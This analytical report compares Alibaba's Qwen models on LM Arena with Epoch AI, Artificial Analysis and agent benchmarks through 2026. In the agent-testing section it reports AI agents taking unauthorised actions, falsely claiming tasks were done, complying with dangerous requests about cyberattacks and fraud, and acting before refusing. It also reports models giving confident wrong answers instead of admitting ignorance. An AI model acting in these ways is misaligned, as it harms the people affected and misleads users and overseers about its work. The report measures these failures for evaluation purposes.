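Alibaba most likely skipped the release and moved on to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which Alibaba Cloud offered to the public through its Qwen Studio chat service. Alibaba may have built that model from the Qwen3.5 preview or trained it separately. If it reused the preview, it presumably changed the model before giving it a new number, so the preview's score of 1464 would not apply to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

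LM Arena designed the preliminary label to disappear once enough people had voted on the released model, but Qwen3.5-Max-Preview apparently had no release, so that condition could not be met. If LM Arena kept the preview in battles after 19 March, the new votes would have reduced any lucky gain in its score just as effectively as votes on a released model. But they could not have shown whether customers ever received the model that earned the score, the question Llama 4 Maverick had raised a year earlier.

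## What other kinds of test say about Qwen models

Nobody seems to have published an independent result for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview apart from its LM Arena scores. Alibaba Cloud cited only LM Arena in its announcement. Outside testers need either a model's weights or an API, and Alibaba seems to have offered neither.

The best substitutes for the preview's own results are those of related Qwen models. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B came out a month earlier and scored 12 points lower on the leaderboard in March, and Alibaba released other Max models before and after the preview. Their results show how Alibaba's models do on tests that don't rely on votes, but they can't show how the preview would have done.

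### Two indices of scored tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, each combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each get a quarter of the weight. One test has 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Another has 40 research-level physics questions. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on, make up 60 percent of the index.

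The Epoch Capabilities Index works more like the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI collects results from its own tests, other leaderboards and developers' reports, then estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Epoch leaves out Elo-style scores, so LM Arena votes don't affect the index.

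Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable. Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The September version of the same model scores 34 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, which uses version 5.0.2 of the index. The tests became harder, and the model is unlikely to have become that much worse in a month.

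Epoch's scores can also shift when new data come in, though much less, so the comparisons below use a single copy of its data wherever possible.

### Twelve models with both kinds of score

The table below matches 12 models from the March text leaderboard with their scores in a copy of the index from Epoch AI. Epoch gives each model one score, so the table uses each model's LM Arena score at its highest-ranked setting. The table leaves out OpenAI's "Chat" models, which may differ from the versions Epoch tested.

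| Model | Arena score, March | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1502 | 155.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1493 | 155.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1486 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1485 | 156.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1475 | 150.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1474 | 149.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1465 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1455 | 149.8 |
| GLM-5 | 1455 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1453 | 148.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1453 | 146.9 |
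| Qwen3.5-397B (hosted) | 1452 | 147.0 |

The 12 models form 66 pairs, two of which are tied on LM Arena. Of the other 64 pairs, 54 (84 percent) are in the same order in the votes and the benchmarks. Kendall's tau is about 0.68.

The two methods agree most often when comparing an American model with a Chinese one. They put the same model ahead in 23 of the 25 untied pairs, and both exceptions involve Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also agree on 30 of the 36 pairs of American models, but on only one of the three pairs of Chinese models. This is what one would expect if both methods measured something similar and the Chinese models were too close together for either to separate them.

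Some American models place higher by benchmarks than by votes. Among the 12 models, GPT-5.4 is fourth by votes and first by benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is seventh by votes and fifth by benchmarks. Voters may like these models' style less, or the benchmarks may favour skills that few LM Arena users ask for.

### Alibaba among the Chinese companies

Excluding the preview, Alibaba was not first in China on any of these measures. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) gave the model 45 points on 17 February, behind Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Alibaba's best Max model at the time, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, had scored 40 three weeks earlier, two points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026).

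| Model | Arena score, March | Artificial Analysis, January–February | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 1455 | 50 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1453 | 47 | 148.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 1452 | 45 | 147.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | outside the top 30 | 42 | 146.6 |

These four models rank in the same order by votes and on Artificial Analysis, although the first three are practically tied by votes. Epoch ranks Kimi first, but its scores for the four models are within two points of each other, and its interval for the Qwen model alone runs from 143.8 to 152.4.

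Alibaba's claim to first place in March therefore depended on the preview, the one model that no scored test seems to have covered. The preview may have been better than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, since a flagship should normally beat a smaller model of the same generation, but the only direct evidence is that it scored higher than both in votes.

The totals also don't show how differently these models behave when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a factual test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance. Qwen3.5-397B answered 30 percent of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time instead of declining. That is about 62 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a score of 30 − 62 = −32. Kimi K2.5 scored −11 and GLM-5 scored −1.

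On LM Arena, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 were three points apart. Voters can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and may well prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know". A leaderboard based on such votes gives developers little reason to reduce confident wrong answers.

### Later Max models

Epoch has scored the two Max models that followed the preview in spring. The table compares them and the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B with a leading American model available at the time and an older American model with about the same score.

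| Qwen model | Released | Epoch score | Leading American model | American model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 Plus (hosted 397B) | February 2026 | 147.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | o3, April 2025, 147.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | April 2026 | 149.8 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | GPT-5, August 2025, 150.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, 153.4 |

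The gap to the leading American model stayed at eight or nine points. Measured in time, it shrank from about ten months to six, but these estimates are rough because each score is uncertain by several points. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

If Qwen3.5-Max-Preview was between the open model and Qwen3.6 Max Preview in ability, its Epoch score would have been between 147 and 150. This is a guess, since a preview can be better or worse than both models. Any score in that range would be near Claude Opus 4.5's and well below Claude Opus 4.6's, which matches where Arena voters placed it.

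Qwen3-Max-Preview ranked third on the text leaderboard in September 2025, while Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* ranks the finished model 13th of 139 at its release. The two rankings count models differently, and LM Arena gives tied models the same rank, but the ten-place difference still suggests that Alibaba's Max models may do better with voters than on benchmarks. The preview's higher rank without style control also suggests this.

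By August 2026, Alibaba had come much closer to the top of Artificial Analysis' index. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 points, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and one point behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its predecessor, Qwen3.7 Max, scored 46. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, found similar progress on an index of workplace tasks, where Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 36.3, Qwen 3.7 Max 50.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max 58.7.

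When version 5 of the index launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. In mid-November, TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026) reported 43 points for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's new flagship, three fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi had the same score at the launch, so the Qwen figure is almost certainly from version 5 too. It is 15 points below Claude Opus 5.5's October score.

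Much of that gap comes from the choice of tests. The best model with open weights (released or promised) was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Some developers may have trained towards the older public tests. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more, and private tests would reveal it. But the new version also gives more weight to difficult scientific work, where American models have a large lead, so the wider gap doesn't prove overfitting.

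Artificial Analysis chose to give science a quarter of the weight, and someone who needs a model for office work could reasonably choose a different weighting. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led a test of work in a computer terminal.

### Tests of agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A vote on a chat answer measures very little of a model's ability to do this, because the voter sees what the model wrote but not whether it can plan, recover from errors or leave a file in the right state.

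In June 2026, LM Arena started Agent Arena, a separate ranking for this kind of work. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions, where the agent does something the user didn't permit, and deceptive completion, where it reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. A model that only chats has few opportunities to take unauthorised actions, and a voter who doesn't check the work might reward deceptive completion.

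On 3 December, LM Arena published a safety ranking that clearly shows the difference between what models say and what they do. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), LM Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and violations of privacy. Each of 15 open-weight models attempted every request five times in an isolated sandbox with no internet connection. Another AI system then judged whether the model had actually helped.

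The models complied in about 15 percent of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6 percent, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 percent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 percent of runs. When each request was tried five times, it complied at least once with 68.3 percent of them. That figure would have been about 95 percent if every attempt had had an independent 44.2 percent chance of compliance, so the model must refuse some requests much more consistently than others.

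In 29.5 percent of cases, a model took an action before it refused. Someone who read only the final message would have counted those cases as refusals. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for those that began by writing a reply.

The 凤凰网科技 article names only those three models, none of them from Alibaba. The ranking is a preview that does not cover closed models, so it could not have included a Qwen model with unreleased weights.

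The clearest agent results for Qwen come from other testers, and they vary widely. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists a final balance of $1 for the hosted Qwen model and $4,432 for GLM-5, though both models' Epoch scores round to 147 and voters rated them almost equally. A long task can turn small weaknesses into a large difference, since one bad decision affects everything after it.

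Qwen3.8 Max did far better on GDPval-AA, which compares the results of office tasks such as preparing a presentation and scores them on an Elo scale. The Decoder reports a score of 1,739 for Qwen3.8 Max, behind only Claude Opus 5 (1,852) and ahead of Kimi K3 (1,685). In early August, Qwen3.8 Max also ranked first worldwide on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index with 55.4, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. The previous best Chinese result was Kimi K3's 50.1.

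The model did much more work to achieve this. It took 64 steps per GDPval-AA task instead of 14, and its input grew 15-fold because the test resends the whole history at each step. On version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index, the September version took 43 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models was 12 minutes. Votes and accuracy scores don't measure the extra work or time, though a user would notice the wait.

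### Can an AI judge predict the votes?

Some benchmarks try to combine the advantages of both methods by having an AI model vote in place of people. This is cheap and fast, but *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate agreement between the AI judges and LM Arena's human voters.

The researchers used Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, all from LM Arena users. Comparing every pair of models takes a lot of computing, so such tests usually compare each model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor. The researchers ranked 22 models this way, using each as the anchor in turn and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

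| Compared with | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge's ranking from all pairings | 0.90 | 95% |
| LM Arena's human ranking | 0.48 | 74% |

Agreement with the human ranking depended on the anchor, ranging from 0.32 (66 percent of pairs) to 0.58 (79 percent). The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't show which of the others was better.

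But a better anchor can't close most of the gap to the human ranking, because the judge's rankings are similar whichever anchor it uses. The remaining gap must come from differences between the judge and the voters, or between the two sets of prompts. Arena-Hard consists mostly of hard questions, while the text leaderboard also includes small talk and simple requests. The researchers had only LM Arena's final scores, not the individual battles, so they could not compare the judge with voters on the same pairs of answers.

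The result also doesn't show that the judge was wrong. An AI judge has no answer key either, and it has its own biases. The benchmark's fixed set of prompts is too small to distinguish closely matched models. With o3 as the anchor, it would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as it has, to separate two models when one wins 55 percent of the informative comparisons. On LM Arena's scale, a 55 percent win rate corresponds to roughly the gap between Qwen's preview and the March leader.

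Votes and Epoch's index agreed more often, on 84 percent of pairs among the 12 models above. The comparison is loose, because agreement depends on how far apart the models are. Still, it suggests that copying the format of a vote doesn't necessarily make a test match voters' opinions more closely.

### Where the company rankings agree and differ

The argument for votes is that people ask new questions every day, which a developer can't train a model on in advance, and judge the answers by what they wanted. They can also compare answers that have no answer key, such as two condolence letters. The argument for scored tests is that many questions have a correct answer, and readers often can't tell whether they got it. The AA-Omniscience result supports the argument for scored tests fairly strongly, at least for factual questions.

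With either method, a company can also improve a model's results by tuning it to please voters or to pass known benchmarks. Private test sets reduce the problem for benchmarks, much as fresh prompts reduce it for votes.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were ahead of every Chinese company in March by all of these methods. Arena voters preferred Anthropic, while OpenAI had Epoch's highest score, 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

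Among American companies, xAI's results differ most clearly between Arena votes and Epoch's index. xAI ranked third by votes with Grok 4.20, but its next version, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored only 148.9 on Epoch's index in April. That is slightly below Qwen3.6 Max Preview and more than two points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All three models came out within four days of each other. The intervals overlap, so xAI may not have been behind, but Epoch's data don't show the clear lead over Chinese companies that xAI had among voters.

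If voters overrated xAI, Alibaba should have ranked slightly higher than fifth. But voters may have overrated the preview's predecessor, and if they overrated the preview too, Moonshot or Zhipu had a better claim to first place among the Chinese labs. Alibaba could have settled whether the preview was overrated by giving outside testers access to it in March.

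## Alibaba's later models and the Chinese ranking to November 2026

Alibaba's March lead among Chinese models lasted less than three weeks. It regained the lead in May and August but lost it to Moonshot both times. On 30 November, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the text leaderboard, in 22nd place.

### Before March 2026

Alibaba's 15th place in March 2026 was a clear drop from the previous autumn, even allowing for ties. LM Arena listed Qwen3-Max-Preview on 8 September 2025, and Geekflare's *Alibaba’s New AI Model Outperforms GPT-5-Chat on Global Leaderboard* reported that it reached the top three.

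Other Chinese companies had also reached the top ten. In older rankings reproduced by MUFG, Yi Large Preview, from the startup 01.AI, was ninth in June 2024, DeepSeek V3 was tenth in April 2025, and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 was eighth on 16 January 2026. By February, no Chinese models were in the top ten.

Ernie 5.0 fell from eighth place to 25th in about two months. Most of the 17 models that passed it were new to the leaderboard, but GPT-5.1-High and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been just below it in January. LM Arena had listed Ernie only two days before the January ranking, so its first score was probably a little too high.

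### April to July

LM Arena listed Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on 7 April, 19 days after Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. On 8 April, GLM-5.1 ranked 14th and the Qwen model 15th, which put Zhipu fifth and Alibaba sixth under the counting rule for companies. MUFG gives no scores, so the size of Zhipu's lead is unknown.

Between 6 and 30 April, LM Arena added text models from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Baidu and Tencent, according to Arena's changelog. Alibaba entered Qwen3.6-Plus on 20 April and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 30 April. By 20 July, both models and Qwen3.5-Max-Preview were outside the top 30 in the weekly summary from IT之家. The model in 30th place had 1468 points, so a score of 1464 would no longer have made the top 30.

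Qwen3.7-Max-Preview did better. It joined the leaderboard on 14 May, and five days later TraeAI's *Qwen 3.7-Max-Preview* (2026), an AI-generated digest of Chinese technology news, listed it 13th, the only Chinese model in the top 15. The digest is a weak source, but the rank is plausible because the model was still 18th on 20 July, with a score of 1475±10.

The model's vote count fell from 3,717 on 20 July to 3,695 two weeks later, so LM Arena had apparently stopped showing it in battles, and its score was unlikely to become more precise. LM Arena added the finished Qwen3.7-Max only to a coding leaderboard, so the preview remained that generation's only Max model on the text leaderboard.

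By then, Moonshot had taken first place among Chinese labs. Its Kimi K3 entered the top ten in July, in ninth place with a score of 1486±11. This matched the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had joined the leaderboard eight months earlier.

### Qwen3.8-Max in August

Alibaba's best result of 2026 came with Qwen3.8-Max. On 3 August, the model ranked fifth with a score of 1496±10 from 3,327 votes, according to IT之家. Anthropic held all four places above it, so Alibaba was second in the world when ranked by company, the method that had put it fifth in March. A week later, IT之家 reported the model's score as 1497 but its rank as sixth, because a new Meta model had entered above it.

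Alibaba had claimed even more before the votes were in, saying on 19 July that the model was "second only" to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). On the August leaderboard, three other Claude models were also ahead of it, though by at most nine points, within the margin of error.

By 7 September, Qwen3.8-Max's score had fallen to 1480±6, in 22nd place, with 13,346 votes, according to IT之家. For the score to fall that far, the roughly 10,000 newer votes alone must have implied a score of about 1475. That is 21 points below the first score, with a margin of about 12 on the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

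One possible cause is that the highest-scoring variant was selected before release, since IT之家 marked Qwen3.8-Max as preliminary on two coding leaderboards in early August. But even with ten equally good variants, each scored with a margin of ±10 points, luck would raise the top score by only about eight points. A change in the users, the opponents or the model may have contributed.

Early scores don't always fall. Kimi K3 had 1486 points in July, 1489 in September and 1488 at the end of November, while its vote count rose from 3,024 to 45,111. By September it ranked 12th and was again first among Chinese models.

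### The end of November and Qwen4-Max

Three Chinese models were in the top 30 on 30 November, according to IT之家:

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488±4 | 45,111 |
| 26 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 1484±4 | 41,147 |
| 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1483±8 | 7,378 |

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was 30th a week earlier, had dropped out. Moonshot led Alibaba by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it was unclear which company had the better model. There were ten times as many votes per model as in March, but the leading Chinese models were still too close to rank reliably.

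Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the top ten, so Moonshot was at best fourth among companies and Alibaba at best fifth. Alibaba may have had the same company rank as in March, even though its best model was 11 places lower.

Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest flagship, is missing from this table. Alibaba launched it in mid-November, and by 23 November it ranked ninth on LM Arena's web development leaderboard and 18th on its agent leaderboard. IT之家 wrote in the headline of that week's summary that Qwen4-Max entered in 18th place, which a reader could easily mistake for its text rank.

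Qwen4-Max was outside the text top 30 at the end of November, probably because it had no text score. A score low enough to leave it out, about 1482 or lower, would have put it behind the older Qwen3.8-Max. That would be surprising, because it led Qwen3.8-Max by 81 points in web development.

A rank can mislead because it doesn't show how far a model is behind the leader. Qwen4-Max was ninth in web development and 70 points behind the leader, so it would win about 40 percent of their battles. Kimi K3 was only 22nd on the text leaderboard, but it would win about 44 percent of its battles against the text leader.

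### The gap to the leader

This table shows the gap between the best Chinese model and the overall leader. Both scores in each row come from the same ranking, and the gap's margin of error combines the intervals of the two scores.

| Date | Leader | Best Chinese model | Its rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, 1502 | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, 1464 | 14th or 15th | 38±11 |
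| 20 July | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1486 | 9th | 21±13 |
| 3 August | Claude Fable 5, 1509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1496 | 5th | 13±12 |
| 7 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1489 | 12th | 18±7 |
| 30 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 22nd | 39±11 |

The gap between the best Chinese model and the leader shrank by about two thirds and then grew back to its original size. These changes are modest in terms of battles, as the best Chinese model would have won about 45 of 100 against the leader in March, 48 in early August and 44 at the end of November.

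The August figure is the least reliable. If Qwen3.8-Max had scored 1480 on 3 August, as it did in September, Kimi K3 would have been the best Chinese model, 24 points behind the leader. The November gap may be slightly too wide for a similar reason, as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead was based on only 4,255 votes. Kimi K3 was 32±6 points behind Google's second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, which had 28,856 votes.

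The gap also combines two different changes, since both the best Chinese model and the leader can improve. Comparing each with one fixed model separates them. Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, the March leader, was still on the leaderboard in November under the name Claude Opus 4.6 (High). (Its vote count carried on from one name to the other, so LM Arena seems only to have renamed it.)

| Date | Best Chinese model, compared with Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | Leader, compared with the same model |
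|---|---|---|
| Late March | −38 | 0 |
| 20 July | −18 | +3 |
| 3 August | −9 | +4 |
| 7 September | −16 | +2 |
| 30 November | −15 | +24 |

Chinese companies made most of their progress between March and July, when the top of the leaderboard hardly moved. Google's first Gemini 4 model joined on 30 September, and by late November the top score was about 20 points higher. The best Chinese score had barely changed, so Google's improvement widened the gap.

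Chinese companies were still behind by this measure. LM Arena listed Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking on 9 February, and nearly ten months later no Chinese model in the top 30 had matched its score.

Comparing March with July is less reliable because LM Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats between those months, a change that could have helped either side.

A company's models can also improve while its text score stays flat. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led LM Arena's web development and agent rankings but scored 1502±8 on the text leaderboard, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise scored no higher than Kimi K3. Users who vote on ordinary chats may no longer notice much of what newer models do better. Text scores are therefore a poor guide to which country's models can do the most demanding work.

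### Departures from the Qwen team

Senior members of Alibaba's Qwen team left in March 2026, the month the preview appeared. They included Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead and best-known public representative. According to a Chinese headline from May, collected by TraeAI, the team was still speeding up after Lin left.

The departures are unlikely to explain the preview's score, because LM Arena listed the model on 19 March and most of the work on it must have come before the leaders left. The effect on later models is harder to judge, because nobody can tell how those models would have turned out if the leaders had stayed. Alibaba kept up its pace at first, with three Max previews on the text leaderboard in eight weeks, and Qwen3.8-Max later scored higher than any of them.

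### Which weights Alibaba released

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* links the turnover to a wider shift from open to closed models. Max models were already closed, so the bigger change was in the Plus tier. Alibaba had released the weights of the model that seems to be behind Qwen3.5-Plus, but in April it kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed. The article names two open models from the Qwen3.6 generation, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, each less than a tenth the size of February's largest open model.

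Qwen3.8-Max was a partial exception. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* counts it as an open-weights model and ranks it second in that group on Artificial Analysis' index. But Feng reported that Alibaba first offered the preview through a subscription and its own Qoder and QoderWork agent services.

Alibaba said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 4.8 terabytes, about six times the download size of February's largest open model. Few people could run such a model, so open weights of this size are mainly useful to cloud companies and large laboratories.

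Competition may explain the exception. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, three days before Alibaba announced its preview. A closed Qwen model would have looked less attractive beside it, especially to developers who want to run a model on their own servers. Alibaba did not give this reason, which is inferred from the timing.

The exception lasted one generation. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights and promised to release smaller models in the series soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

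### Commercial aims

Alibaba probably keeps its flagship models closed to make money. Any cloud company can sell access to a model with open weights and a permissive licence, often without paying the developer, but customers have to buy access to a closed model from Alibaba or a partner. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also concludes that Alibaba wants its best models to bring in revenue rather than reach as many people as possible, and notes that Alibaba has also begun charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool.

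Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, calls the model "our next proprietary model" and directs developers to the company's paid API, but doesn't explain why the weights are closed.

The prices suggest that Alibaba wants many customers rather than a high margin on each. IT之家 lists the following prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $4.50 |
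| Qwen3.8-Max | $2 | $6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

Qwen4-Max cost a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max, and its output price was about a ninth of Claude Fable 5.2's. Alibaba may have set a low price to draw businesses to its cloud, where they may also pay for storage and other computing. It could equally have had to charge less because customers preferred other models. The prices don't show whether Alibaba sold the models at a profit.

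### Previews as a regular practice

From September 2025 to May 2026, Alibaba entered Max previews of Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 on the text leaderboard. Only Qwen3 Max had a finished version there by late October 2026. All of Alibaba's Max scores for text in the first half of 2026 therefore came from models it still called previews.

Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen3.8 on its own services, but the model appeared on the text leaderboard two weeks later without "preview" in its name.

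Alibaba says it releases previews to help develop its models. In April, Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was "still under active development" and welcomed feedback from users. LM Arena is useful for this because people vote on the models' answers to real questions.

A preview also lets Alibaba announce a result before a product is ready, as it did in March. Publicity is probably part of the motive, though Alibaba has not said so. In August, IT之家 also marked models from Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent as preliminary, so the practice isn't specific to Alibaba.
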